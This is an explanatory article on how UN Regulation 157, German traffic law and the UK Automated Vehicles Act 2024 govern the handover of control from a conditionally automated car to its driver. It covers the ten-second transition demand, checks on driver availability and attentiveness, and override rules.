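# How the law designs the human takeover of a self-driving car: UN Regulation 157, German law and the UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024

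## Conditional automation and the kinds of law that govern it

In conditional automation, which engineers call Level 3, a system does all the driving within set conditions. The person at the wheel need not watch the road but must take over when the system requests it. In a typical case, the system is driving in a motorway traffic jam while the person reads the news on the car's central display. There has been a serious crash ahead, and emergency crews are sending traffic off at the next exit. The system cannot deal with this, so it issues a transition demand, a request that the human take control. The news disappears from the display. The person looks up, works out what is going on, takes the wheel and drives to the exit. If they had not responded, the car would have brought itself to a stop.

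The crash scene is an example from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering standard that defines the levels of driving automation. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires the blank display and the automatic stop. It sets the international rules for automated lane keeping systems (ALKS), which drive a car on motorways at up to 130 km/h.

The handoff is the whole process from the first warning until the human is driving or the car has stopped, and the takeover is the human's part in it. Several bodies of law, written by different institutions, apply during those few seconds. Vehicle rules set out what the car must do and traffic law what the person must do, but they treat timing differently. An ALKS must normally wait at least ten seconds after demanding a takeover before it starts to stop the car, whereas German traffic law requires the driver to take over without undue delay and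 specifies no number of seconds.

### Who responds when the system reaches its limit

SAE's scale runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, a system that can drive wherever a human could. Two terms hold it together. The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving: steering, braking, accelerating, and watching and responding to traffic. It leaves out the choice of destination and route. (Regulation 157 has a narrower definition, covering only the vehicle's movements along and across the road, but since an ALKS must also manage all situations while it is active, the difference has little practical effect.)

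The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is built to work, such as the type of road, the weather, the time of day and the speed of traffic. For an ALKS, the road must be closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The boundary of the domain can be unclear. SAE International gives the example of a motorway system that needs visible lane markings. If the markings fade for a short stretch, the system keeps driving by using its map and the car in front, but it requests a takeover if they vanish for longer.

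The difference between Levels 2, 3 and 4 is who must respond when the system reaches its limit. They can look identical from the passenger seat, because in all three the car steers itself and controls its own speed.

At Level 2 the driver is in charge throughout. The system recognises only some of what happens on the road, so the driver has to watch both the traffic and the system and step in at once when needed, possibly without warning. Under *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers such systems and was published in the Official Journal of the European Union, the driver remains responsible for control at all times.

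At Level 3 the fallback is still a human, whom SAE calls the "fallback-ready user". This user need not monitor anything but must be receptive, which SAE International explains by comparison with a fire alarm that people notice without having watched for it. Receptivity covers more than the system's own requests. If a front tyre bursts, the user should feel the car pull to one side and act, whether or not a request comes. The user is not expected to notice that the glass has dropped out of a door mirror. After a request, a Level 3 system can keep driving for "at least several seconds", and the standard gives no more exact figure.

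At Level 4 the system itself must respond. Suppose a Level 4 motorway feature reaches the end of the motorway while the person in the driver's seat is asleep. It may well sound an alert, since somebody has to drive the rest of the way, but SAE treats that person as a passenger, unlike the Level 3 user, and the design does not rely on them. If the passenger does not wake, the car finds a safe way to stop.

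Automatic stopping makes the levels somewhat harder to tell apart. Level 2 cars approved under Regulation 171 must come to a halt if the driver ignores repeated warnings. Every ALKS must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre, an automatic stop, if nobody takes over, which is more than SAE expects of Level 3. ALKS is still usually classified as Level 3, although one could argue that a car that always stops itself belongs at Level 4. SAE assigns levels by the role each party is expected to play, and the designers of an ALKS expect the driver to respond. The stop covers the cases in which the driver does not. The levels also set only minimum capabilities, so a Level 3 system may do more than its level requires.

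SAE International's levels do not determine what a person may lawfully do, so knowing that a car has a Level 3 feature is not enough to know whether reading the news in it is an offence. SAE describes the levels as "technical rather than legal" and warns that words such as "driver" may have another meaning in law. The manufacturer also determines the level of its own system.

### Vehicle rules, traffic law and liability

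Vehicle rules determine whether a model may go on sale. Many countries apply them through type approval, in which an authority certifies that a vehicle model meets the technical rules. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead. Under a 1958 UN treaty, usually known as the 1958 Agreement, countries that apply the same UN regulation recognise each other's approvals under that regulation.

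To get an ALKS approved, the manufacturer applies to an approval authority, documents how the system works and submits a representative vehicle to a technical service. The technical service inspects the manufacturer's safety approach and tests the car on a track and on public roads. If the vehicle meets the requirements, the authority must grant approval and notify the other countries that apply the regulation. Each car of that type then carries a mark with the letter E and the number of the approving country. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to Regulation 157, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or China.

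All of these duties fall on the manufacturer. Regulation 157 mentions the driver constantly, but it does so to define how the system must react to what the driver does. According to its introduction, the measures are "without prejudice to driver behaviour rules" in the countries concerned. At the time of drafting, the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety was still discussing what such rules should contain. This UN body is separate from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which produces the vehicle regulations.

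The display in the opening example shows how the vehicle rules differ from traffic law. Regulation 157 requires the screen to stop showing the news as soon as the transition demand begins. The country's traffic law determines whether the driver was allowed to read the news a minute earlier, or to hold a phone while doing so. The vehicle rules incorporate traffic law at one point, by requiring an active ALKS to obey the local traffic rules that concern the driving task. This requirement is also a condition of approval, so the manufacturer must meet it.

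Traffic law is mostly national, but a treaty underlies it. The *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), known as the Vienna Convention, has been in force since 1977. Its Article 8 causes trouble for automated driving because it requires every moving vehicle to have a driver and provides that "every driver shall at all times be able to control his vehicle". The second requirement was already under review in June 2013, according to a UN session report on the regulatory site GlobalAutoRegs. A 2016 amendment eased it by treating systems that influence how a vehicle is driven as compatible with Article 8 if they meet the UN vehicle rules, or if the driver can override them or switch them off.

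The first sentence took longer. A new Article 34 bis treats the requirement of a driver as satisfied while a vehicle is using an automated driving system, provided that the system complies with the technical rules for vehicles and with "domestic legislation governing operation". UNECE's *Amendments to Article 1 and new Article 34bis* (2020) sets out the article with an explanation by seven governments. (UNECE is the UN Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts both of the forums above.) The article entered into force on 14 July 2022, according to *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch treaty database.

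Both conditions have to hold, so type approval alone is not enough. The effect of Article 34 bis is also limited to each country's own territory, and the seven governments made clear that no state has to accept automated driving because a neighbour does. One country's approval of an ALKS may be valid in dozens of others as certification of the car, but it does not give the person in the driver's seat the right to look away from the road in any of them.

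How much Article 34 bis changed is debatable. The UK government (2021) considered it "merely clarificatory", on the grounds that the Vienna Convention and its 1949 predecessor were already flexible enough. That is quite plausible for conditional automation, because a human sits at the wheel, can override the system at any time, and can easily be regarded as the driver. The requirement that a driver be able to control the vehicle "at all times" is harder to reconcile with this view, since someone absorbed in a news article can take control soon but not immediately. Article 34 bis deals only with whether the vehicle has a driver. It leaves national legislators to decide what that driver may do while the system is driving and how quickly they must retake control.

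Legal systems use different terms for the person who takes over from the automated system. The glossary *Automated Driving Roles* compares them. German law keeps the ordinary word for a driver, *Fahrzeugführer*, even while the system is driving. UK law calls the same person a user-in-charge and gives them immunity from certain driving offences. The newest UN rules use the term "fallback user". Each legal system attaches its own duties and protections to its term, so the terms are not equivalent.

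Liability, the remaining body of law, applies after something has gone wrong. Criminal law determines whether the person at the wheel, or somebody at the manufacturer, committed an offence and can be punished. Civil law determines who must pay compensation, and that can be someone who did nothing wrong. In Germany the keeper of a car, the person who runs it on their own account, is strictly liable for harm from its operation, whether a person or the system was steering. Type approval does not determine either kind of liability, but Regulation 157 does help provide evidence. It requires every ALKS to have a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), a recorder from which investigators can establish how the system and the driver interacted.

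### The instruments by date

| Date | Instrument | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | German act amending the Road Traffic Act | The driver who uses an automated system and must take over from it |
| January 2021 | UN Regulation 157, original version | Type approval of ALKS, up to 60 km/h |
| July 2021 | German act on autonomous driving | Vehicles that need no driver |
| January 2023 | UN Regulation 157, 01 series of amendments | Type approval of ALKS, up to 130 km/h and with lane changes |
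| May 2024 | UK Automated Vehicles Act | Authorisation of self-driving vehicles, and the legal position of the people and companies behind them |
| June 2026 (adoption) | UN rules on automated driving systems | Approval of automated driving systems in general, on the basis of a safety case |

The German acts of 2017 and 2021 both amended the Road Traffic Act, and both remain in force. The 2017 act applies to conditional automation because it governs the driver who must take over. The 2021 act covers vehicles that need no driver and puts a person outside the vehicle, the technical supervision, in the driver's place.

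The bodies of law have also developed at different speeds. Germany gave drivers a statutory duty to take over from an automated system in 2017, three and a half years before any manufacturer could obtain approval for an ALKS under Regulation 157. In Britain, Parliament has passed the 2024 Act, but *Automated Driving Roles* lists its full authorisation regime as not yet in operation, so the role of user-in-charge so far exists only in the legislation.

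The 2026 rules exist in two texts, adopted in separate votes. One is a regulation under the 1958 Agreement, numbered 185 in the GlobalAutoRegs record of the final draft. The other belongs to a 1998 agreement and has direct legal effect only once countries write it into their own law. Reports differ on when the rules start to apply. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a date about one month after adoption, while François Guichard, the secretary of the UN working party on automated vehicles, expected January 2027 in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Guichard's date is more likely for the regulation under the 1958 Agreement, because Regulation 157 went through the same procedure and was adopted in June 2020 but took effect in January 2021.

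## The transition demand and its ten seconds

Two parts of Regulation 157 govern the request to take over. Paragraph 5.4 covers when an ALKS must issue a transition demand and how the car must behave while the demand lasts, including the ten-second minimum wait. Paragraph 6.4 covers what the driver must see, hear and feel.

### What triggers a demand

UN Regulation 157 first requires the system to recognise every situation in which it has to return control to the driver. The manufacturer lists the types of situation in its application for approval, so that the technical service can check the car against them. How early the system must issue the transition demand depends on the cause.

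A planned event is one that the system knows about in advance, such as the exit where the driver's route leaves the motorway. The system must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before it gets there, even if the driver never responds. An unplanned event is one that the system could not have known about when the driver switched it on, but that is very likely to happen at some point. The regulation's examples are roadworks, bad weather, approaching emergency vehicles, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck. The system must issue the demand as soon as it detects an unplanned event or any failure that affects its ability to meet the regulation.

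Drivers can also trigger a demand by pressing the brake or accelerator beyond a certain threshold, switching on the indicator, leaving the seat or unbuckling the belt. The system also issues a demand if a condition for using it is no longer met, for example because the data recorder stops working, or if the car has been in a collision after which national traffic rules require it to stop. The recorder logs the reason for each demand, so an investigator can later tell whether a sensor failed or the driver unbuckled.

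Cars that can change lanes by themselves must not start a lane change if the system has determined that a transition demand will come during it, presumably because a driver who looks up between two lanes has more to work out.

### What the driver sees, hears and feels

A transition demand must include, from the start, a visual signal and either a sound, a haptic signal (one the driver can feel), or both. The instruction to take over must be intuitive and unambiguous and include a picture of hands on a steering wheel. An indicator close to the driver's line of sight, which shows that the system is active, changes at the same moment, for instance by flashing slowly or changing colour.

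The car's own entertainment also stops when the system issues a transition demand or switches off, whichever comes first. For someone watching a film on the central screen, the blank display removes a distraction and acts as another signal. The rule doesn't affect phones, laptops or books, so a driver absorbed in one of those depends entirely on the other signals.

The demand must escalate within four seconds and stay escalated until it ends. The escalated demand must include a constant or intermittent haptic warning, unless the car is at a standstill. The manufacturer can choose the form of this warning. It could be a short jolt of the brakes, since paragraph 5.4 allows for a haptic warning that brings a slow-moving car (below 20 km/h) to a halt. Someone wearing headphones and looking at a phone could miss a chime and a flashing symbol, but would be much less likely to miss a jolt.

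### What the car does in the meantime

While the demand lasts, the system keeps driving. It must still stay in its lane, keep its distance and brake for whatever is in front, and it must run the wipers, lights and demister so that the driver can see out when taking over. It may slow down for safety, but it may not stop unless the traffic requires it or the jolt just described causes it. If the car stops, it can stay there, but the system must turn on the hazard lights within five seconds.

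A transition demand ends only when the driver takes over and the system switches off, or when the minimum risk manoeuvre starts. Under paragraph 5.4.4.1, the manoeuvre may start "earliest 10 s after the start of the transition demand". The instruction on the display then becomes more urgent, for example with a steering wheel flashing red. The driver can still take over while the car is coming to a stop.

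If a severe failure occurs, the car may begin to stop immediately instead of giving the driver ten seconds. The regulation distinguishes between a severe failure of the ALKS, such as the loss of an electronic control unit, and a severe failure of the vehicle, such as a loss of power, failed brakes or a burst tyre. Both categories are narrow. A single failed sensor does not count unless something else also impairs safe operation, so the car needs a fair amount of redundancy to keep driving for at least ten seconds after an ordinary sensor failure.

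The exception allows an immediate stop but does not require one. The manufacturer must declare which failures will trigger such a stop. The regulation allows for the possibility that the system can no longer meet its other requirements after such a failure, but the system must still aim to let the driver take back control safely.

### A minimum for the car

The rule requires the car to wait at least ten seconds for the driver to respond, and it sets no maximum. A manufacturer may let the demand run for twenty seconds if the car can drive safely for that long. In some situations it may have to allow more than ten, because paragraph 5.4.2 separately requires "sufficient time" for a safe transition. If a manufacturer's own tests showed that drivers regularly needed fifteen seconds, it could hardly defend a system that always waited ten.

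The regulation also doesn't entitle the driver to use the full ten seconds. Someone who understands the request after two seconds and then finishes typing a message has not broken Regulation 157, which places no duties on drivers, but may well have broken traffic law. The UK government's *Revised monitoring and control tests and assessment of ALKS against those tests* proposed requiring drivers to respond to a transition demand or risk breaching the motorway traffic regulations. It reasoned that the automatic stop is a last resort because a car stopping in its lane endangers the vehicles behind it. A driver who deliberately lets the ten seconds run out therefore puts other road users at risk.

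### How far ahead a planned demand must come

For a planned event, the ten seconds translate into a distance. Suppose the system cannot drive beyond a certain exit and nobody responds to the demand. The car continues at constant speed for ten seconds and then brakes at a steady 4 m/s², the highest deceleration the system should normally aim for in a minimum risk manoeuvre. If *v* is the speed in metres per second, the car travels 10*v* metres during the wait and another *v*²/8 metres while braking to a stop.

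At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 m during the ten-second wait and another 163 m while braking. The demand must therefore come about 524 m before the exit, and the car stops about 19 seconds after it. At 60 km/h, the car travels 167 m during the wait and 35 m while braking, about 200 m in all, and stops after about 14 seconds.

A real system would probably allow a larger margin. Braking at 2 m/s² instead of 4 would be easier on the traffic behind, but at 130 km/h it would double the braking distance and bring the total to 687 m. Every extra second of waiting adds 36 m. If the car instead slows evenly from 130 to 100 km/h during the ten seconds of the demand and then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs only about 416 m.

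All of these distances are far greater than the range at which the car's sensors must detect something on the road. At 130 km/h that range is 150 m, less than a third of the 524 m. A car whose sensors only just meet the requirement would detect the exit too late, so it needs advance information from a map or the route. This is why the regulation defines a planned event as one known in advance.

### When there is no time to ask

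The forward detection range is the distance at which the system can reliably recognise a target, with an allowance for wear over the life of the car. The manufacturer declares it and the technical service verifies it in tests. The required minimum rises with the top speed the system is designed for. The table shows some of the minimum ranges and the time the car would take to cover each one and reach a stationary obstacle in its lane. The times assume constant speed, and the last column shows how long the system can wait before it must brake at 5 m/s², the deceleration on which the regulation bases its minimum ranges.

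| Speed | Minimum detection range | Time until the car reaches the obstacle | Time left before braking must begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 2.8 s | 1.1 s |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 2.7 s | 0.5 s |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 3.2 s | 0.5 s |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 4.2 s | 0.5 s |

A transition demand is useless here. At 130 km/h an unbraked car would hit the obstacle 4.2 seconds after detecting it, when the haptic warning might have only just begun. At 60 km/h it could crash before the haptic warning was due. Sensors better than the minimum would help, but they would have to detect the obstacle from 361 m away to give the driver ten seconds at 130 km/h, and the driver would still need room to brake.

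The system therefore has to deal with the obstacle itself. Regulation 157 requires it to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane from any speed at which it may be active. On a wet road or in poor visibility, it must lower its maximum speed to suit the available grip and detection range. Firm braking is enough if the system detects the obstacle at full range and reacts at once. If it detects the obstacle later, or something appears closer to the car, there may be an imminent collision risk, meaning a risk of a collision that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot prevent. The system must then carry out an emergency manoeuvre.

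In an emergency manoeuvre, the car can brake as hard as it is able to, swerve, or both. It must stay within its lane markings while swerving unless its sensors can detect enough to the front, side and rear to assess the risk of leaving the lane. Crossing the line must also be at least as safe as braking, and must not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake harder than it can manage.

The regulation requires an ALKS to avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts into the gap ahead if there is enough time. The time to collision, measured when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 m over the lane marking, must exceed the difference in speed divided by 12 m/s², plus 0.35 seconds. If the other car is 36 km/h (10 m/s) slower, this threshold is about 1.2 seconds, which is too short for a driver to put down a book and avoid the crash. The requirement applies only if the other car holds its speed and its sideways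 movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the measurement.

The regulation recognises that a system may not be able to avoid every collision outside the conditions the regulation specifies. Even then, the system must not switch itself off, so a manufacturer cannot design it to hand a hopeless situation to the driver at the last moment. An emergency manoeuvre need not lead to a takeover. The regulation requires only a visual signal for the manoeuvre, and the system continues to drive once the danger has passed. If the driver tries to switch the system off during the manoeuvre, it may stay on until the risk of collision has gone.

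The German Federal Highway Research Institute had set out the case for this division of labour before anyone drafted the ALKS rules. In *Development of Requirements for Automatically Commanded Steering Functions*, Gail, Bartels and colleagues considered sudden events such as a deer crossing the road or a pedestrian stepping out. They concluded that it would be "careless" to hope that a transition request could enable the driver to cope. Conventional emergency braking systems, they noted, start with warnings and partial braking because the driver might prefer to steer around the obstacle. An automated system doesn't have to allow for the driver's intention, so it can brake at full force immediately. They were writing about Level 2, where the driver is supposed to be watching, so the argument is stronger for a driver who is allowed to read.

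### From four seconds to ten

The ten-second period was originally four seconds. In February 2015 a UN working party on brakes and running gear set up a group to revise Regulation 79, the UN rules on steering, which then allowed continuous automatic steering only up to 10 km/h. The group started with systems that require the driver to monitor the road at all times.

That November it discussed a driving simulator study by Japan's National Traffic Safety and Environment Laboratory (NTSEL). According to the notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Results of NTSEL study on ACSF transition time* (2015), the Dutch delegate objected that the participants had known something was going to happen, so the measured times were probably a minimum. The German delegate found the test very realistic because some of the drivers had been drowsy, which an editor's note attributes to jet lag. Some of the delegates had apparently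 taken part themselves. Sweden asked about an odd result in which drivers responded faster without a warning than with one. Japan interpreted this to mean that people relax when they expect the system to warn them. If that is right, it also matters for conditional automation, where drivers have good reason to expect a warning.

Summing up, the chair said that two seconds should be the minimum and that four were appropriate. GlobalAutoRegs' *Japan proposal for ACSF automated-to-manual steering transition time requirements* (2015) describes a sliding scale that Japan had also put forward, from two to four seconds depending on circumstances such as a curve or a lane change. Sweden and the Netherlands were worried about the figures, and the Dutch delegate thought they might be too low. OICA, the international association of car manufacturers, replied that four seconds should be enough, according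 to GlobalAutoRegs. The group agreed on four seconds under normal conditions, with an immediate warning in an emergency.

Technical limits were a consideration alongside human reaction times. According to the session notes at GlobalAutoRegs, the chair expected that four seconds "can be achieved" by the time the regulation entered into force, apparently a remark about engineering. Gail and colleagues explained that this was difficult because a Level 2 system cannot go on driving for many seconds once it has passed the limits of what it can handle. They preferred to call the four seconds a "hands on time", since an attentive driver needs little more than to take hold of the wheel. They wrote that the group would have to rework the parameters for conditional automation.

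The group returned to the question in 2018. For that year, GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 79* lists studies of Level 3 transitions by NTSEL and by an organisation called LAB, and a Korean comparison of takeover times by demographics, behaviour and strength of warning. Japanese researchers were also studying what drivers might safely do while the system was driving. SIP-adus (2018), a Japanese workshop presentation, described a motorway simulator experiment that measured the time from the transition demand until the driver resumed manual operation. Japanese law at the time prohibited drivers from gazing at the navigation display or using a handheld phone, so the question was whether a Level 3 system could make such activities acceptable.

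By January 2019 the group had reached a consensus on the transition demand provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Status report of the ACSF informal group* (2019). The ten-second figure seems to have remained open for longer. A European Commission draft from autumn 2019 (the United Nations drafting papers include a revision dated 18 November) still had it in square brackets, which UN drafts usually use for wording not yet agreed. That draft required the system to keep driving for "at least" ten seconds. In the adopted text, ten seconds is instead the minimum time before the minimum risk manoeuvre starts.

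It is unclear why the group settled on ten seconds rather than eight or fifteen. An increase from four makes sense, because a driver who has been reading, unlike one who has been watching the road, must first work out what is happening. The 2018 studies are the most likely basis for the exact figure, though it may equally have been a compromise between what drivers needed and what manufacturers could build. Britain's Department for Transport has since had doubts about whether ten seconds is enough. Some participants in a study took longer than that to take over, according to IOTA's *DfT concern over 10 second rule for all lane keeping systems*.

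The negotiators were also drafting for slow traffic. Their 2019 papers concern a "low-speed" ALKS, and the original regulation limited the system to 60 km/h. The 01 series of amendments more than doubled the permitted speed but kept the ten seconds. There is a case for keeping them, since a person probably needs about as long to put down a book and understand a traffic situation at 130 km/h as at 60. However, hurried mistakes are more dangerous at the higher speed. For this, the regulation relies on longer detection ranges and, above 60 km/h, on the car's ability to change lanes during the automatic stop, rather than on a longer waiting time.

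Later proposals have concerned parts of the text other than the ten seconds. One from July 2022, listed among the United Nations papers, was meant to clarify the rules on the data recorder. In November 2023 France proposed new wording on resistance to magnetic and electrical fields. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2023) lists that proposal as superseded.

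## How the car checks that the driver is available and has taken over

A transition demand is useful only if someone in the driver's seat can respond to it. The United Nations text of Regulation 157 therefore requires two checks on the driver. The system checks availability the whole time it is active, to establish whether the driver could respond to a demand. It checks attentiveness during the takeover, to establish whether the driver is looking at the road. Conditional automation is meant to allow a driver to be available but not attentive, for example while engrossed in a film.

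### Before the system starts

An ALKS is off whenever the driver starts the car. (The World Forum has since adopted new terminology for this starting status, according to GlobalAutoRegs.) It becomes active only if the driver deliberately switches it on and certain conditions are met. The driver must be available and in the seat with the belt fastened. The data recorder must be working, the self-check must have succeeded, and there must be no failure that affects the system's safety or function. The road must be of the permitted type, and the weather and other conditions must be suitable. The regulation suggests checking that the sensors have detected an object at their full declared range since the car started, as one possible self-check. The display must show when the system is unavailable.

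Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, the first system approved under Regulation 157, needs a camera view of the driver's head and both eyes. *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025), a review for Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, reports from the car's manual that sunglasses with very dark or polarising lenses prevent the system from working, as do glasses that block infrared light.

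### Signs of availability

The system issues a transition demand if the driver is out of the seat for more than one second. Even if the driver stays in the seat, the system must treat them as unavailable unless at least two criteria have each shown within the last 30 seconds that they are available. The regulation's examples of criteria are the use of a control that only the driver operates, blinking, eye closure, and conscious head or body movements. The manufacturer chooses the criteria and must justify their number, combination and timing with documented evidence. It may shorten the 30-second period but not extend it. The system may also treat the driver as unavailable at any time, for instance when the driver's eyes stay shut.

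When the system no longer has evidence that the driver is available, it must immediately give a distinctive warning, whose form the manufacturer decides. If the driver does not react appropriately, the system must issue a transition demand within 15 seconds. The same sequence applies if the system can monitor fewer than two criteria, which might happen if the driver puts on dark glasses during the journey.

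An earlier draft was much more lenient. In July 2019 the UN working group was considering four criteria, and meeting any one of them would have been enough for a driver to count as available. One was having used a driver's control within the last 180 seconds, though the group had not yet agreed on that figure. A driver who pressed a button and then fell asleep could have counted as available for three minutes. At 60 km/h, the speed then planned, the car would travel 3 km in that time.

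### A driver who falls asleep

Suppose a driver at 130 km/h blinks, moves their head and then immediately falls asleep. Under the adopted text, the system may rely on those last signs of availability for 30 seconds. It then warns the driver for up to 15 seconds, so the transition demand can come as late as 45 seconds after the driver fell asleep. If the driver sleeps through the demand too, the minimum risk manoeuvre can start ten seconds later, at 55 seconds. Braking at 4 m/s² takes another nine seconds. The car stops about 64 seconds after the driver fell asleep, having travelled about 2.1 km, the first 1.1 km without any warning.

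A longer demand or gentler braking would add to this. But a well-designed system should be much faster. If it treats the driver as unavailable after four seconds of closed eyes and nothing else changes, the car stops after about 38 seconds and 1.2 km. Issuing the demand without a preliminary warning could save up to another 15 seconds.

For most of this time the system is driving normally, so a sleeping driver is not in immediate danger. But if something happens that the system cannot handle alone, the driver may have to both wake up and take over within the ten seconds of a transition demand.

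### Tests of the criteria

Son and Park (2021), in *Driving behavior Analysis to Verify the Criteria of a Driver Monitoring System*, compared the 2019 draft and a similar Korean rule with recordings of 52 drivers, half younger and half older, on rural roads, city streets and motorways. The drivers blinked 19.5 times a minute on average. Son and Park recommended a minimum of four blinks a minute, but the drivers' lowest counts on rural roads averaged only 4.2, so some alert drivers probably fell below the minimum.

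Son and Park counted only sideways head turns of at least 12 degrees, roughly what it takes to look in a door mirror, because a nod might be a sign of sleep. The drivers made such a turn every 18.1 seconds on average, but their longest gaps averaged 55.3 seconds. Son and Park endorsed the Korean limit of 35 seconds, which they reached by taking the midpoint between the longest average gap in any group of drivers and the shortest average maximum gap. This midpoint is a compromise between too many warnings and too few, and doesn't measure which drivers can take over.

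The UN limit of 30 seconds is tighter still. A typical alert driver would at some point fail a criterion based on mirror checks alone, and a system with only one other criterion would then give a needless warning. Son and Park point out that too many warnings lead people to ignore them or stop using the system, so manufacturers have good reason to monitor three or more signs, or to count smaller movements. The drivers in their study were also driving manually, whereas someone watching a film has no need to check mirrors and probably moves less.

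In a companion paper, Son and Park examined eye closure. Ten people who had slept for less than four hours drove along a straight, empty motorway in a simulator. Six of them dozed off a total of 30 times, with their eyes shut for 4.3 seconds on average and 11.2 seconds at most. The paper supports a limit of four seconds, though one participant accounted for 14 of the episodes. Most episodes ended when the car drifted out of its lane and the driver crashed or heard the rumble of the road edge. An ALKS would keep the car in its lane, so drivers would lose these cues to wake up and their eyes would probably stay shut for longer, though this should also make sleep easier to detect.

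Neither experiment tested a working availability system, and Regulation 157 doesn't prescribe a performance test for one. The approval authority assesses the manufacturer's evidence and verifies the availability criteria during the track and road tests, but no rule sets the share of sleeping drivers that the system must detect. According to Deans and colleagues, drowsiness warnings in ordinary EU cars must detect at least 40% of cases in which a driver is struggling to stay awake, and the manufacturer must show this with at least ten participants. Euro NCAP, the European programme that publishes safety ratings for new cars, recommends the same 40% for drowsiness, microsleep and sleep in its 2026 protocol, but it has no protocol for Level 3.

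These low figures don't carry over directly to an ALKS. A drowsiness warning system has to recognise sleep, whereas an ALKS has to find signs that the driver is awake and must treat the driver as unavailable if it finds none. If its camera misses a blink, it gives an unnecessary warning. A false sign of wakefulness, such as a lolling head mistaken for a conscious movement, is more dangerous because the system could then treat a sleeping driver as available.

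Even a perfect availability check would not show how well the driver understands the traffic. A driver who blinks normally and shifts in the seat passes, whether they are glancing at the road, writing an email or lost in thought. This is deliberate to some extent, but how long a driver needs to take over depends partly on what they were doing, and none of the regulation's example criteria covers that.

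When the UN rules were new, *General Safety Regulation* (Huysamen, Collins and Wardle, 2021), a study for the European Commission, found that technical limitations prevented continuous and reliable monitoring of drowsiness, mental attention and secondary tasks (whatever else the driver is doing). It nevertheless called for future rules to cover secondary tasks and sudden illness. Cameras have improved since then, but Deans and colleagues note that they still cannot reliably identify a driver who looks at the road without taking it in. Researchers are working on more detailed measures. *Driver-Net* (2025), for example, proposes combining several cameras to estimate a driver's awareness of the situation and readiness to take over.

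### What ends the system's control

Regulation 157 distinguishes between overriding the system and deactivating it. When the driver overrides the system, the driver's input takes priority over its steering or speed control, but the system remains active. Deactivating the system ends automated driving. The table shows what the driver's main actions do, assuming each input exceeds the threshold that protects against accidental contact.

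| Driver's action | Normal automated driving | During a transition demand |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the dedicated switch while in control of the steering | System switches off | System switches off |
| Steers while holding the wheel | System switches off | System switches off |
| Overrides the system with the brake or accelerator while holding the wheel | System switches off | System switches off |
| Brakes harder than the system without holding the wheel | Car slows, transition demand starts | Car slows, demand continues |
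| Takes hold of the wheel and looks at the road | System keeps driving | System switches off |
| Takes hold of the wheel and looks at a phone | System keeps driving | System keeps driving, demand continues |

The dedicated switch for turning the system off is the same one that turns it on, and it must stay visible while the system is active. It must be protected against accidental use, for example by requiring a double press. The manufacturer must also ensure that the driver has control of the steering when the system is turned off, for example by putting the switch on the steering wheel.

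This concern with steering explains the rule on the brake pedal. In an ordinary car, tapping the brake switches off cruise control, but the driver is already steering. With an ALKS, the driver may not be holding the wheel, so if the brake pedal alone switched the system off, the car could be left with nobody steering at up to 130 km/h. Pressing the pedal therefore slows the car, while the system keeps steering and signals that the driver must take over. If the driver then takes hold of the wheel while still braking harder than the system, automated driving ends.

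The accelerator works similarly, except that the manufacturer may choose whether it overrides the system. Pressing it must not make the system breach the regulation's requirements, for example by taking the car above 130 km/h under automated control.

According to the regulation's introduction, the driver can override the system "at any time", but paragraph 6.3.6 contains an exception. The system may reduce or suppress a driver's input if it detects that the input itself creates an imminent risk of collision. If a startled driver steers sharply towards a car in the next lane, the system may resist, and the suppressed steering doesn't switch the system off. The recorder must log the event. The exception doesn't allow the system to ignore a driver merely because it could drive better. After a severe failure, the manufacturer may use different strategies for override and deactivation, which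 it must declare and the technical service must assess.

### Holding the wheel while looking at a phone

The most natural response to a demand is to take hold of the wheel. It is also the only response for which the regulation requires the driver to be attentive before the system switches off. The system must confirm at least one of the following: the driver is looking mainly at the road ahead, the driver is looking at the rear-view mirrors, or the driver's head movement is directed mainly towards the driving task. The manufacturer declares how the system confirms this and may use other criteria that are equally safe.

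A driver who hears the demand and takes the wheel with one hand, but keeps reading a message on the phone in the other, meets none of the criteria, so the system keeps driving and the demand continues. If the driver looks up after six seconds, the system can switch off. If the driver still hasn't looked up after ten seconds, the car can begin its minimum risk manoeuvre, which the driver can still end by holding the wheel and looking at the road.

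The same driver can still get control without looking up, by turning the wheel firmly enough or by pressing the brake while holding the wheel. For steering, the force and duration required must vary with the attentiveness criteria, presumably so that an inattentive driver has to make a clearer effort. The text contains no such adjustment for the pedals or the switch. One reason for this leniency is that a car could also be dangerous if it rejected a deliberate command because its camera had misread the driver's eyes. But it means that the attentiveness check mainly prevents accidental takeovers and cannot stop a determined driver from taking over without looking up.

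It would also be hard to prove afterwards what had happened. The recorder must log whether the driver deactivated the system with the switch or by steering, braking or accelerating. It does not have to log that a driver only took hold of the wheel and looked up, or where the driver was looking.

A driver can also pass the check without understanding what is happening on the road. A 2024 review for the US road safety agency, cited by Deans and colleagues, reported that drivers supervising Level 2 systems often failed to respond promptly to a threat even with their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. Those drivers were supposed to be watching throughout, whereas someone who has just looked up from a phone has had less time to take in the traffic.

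### After the system switches off

When the system switches off, the indicator that showed it was active must change or disappear. A sound must accompany this, unless the driver was responding to a demand that already included one.

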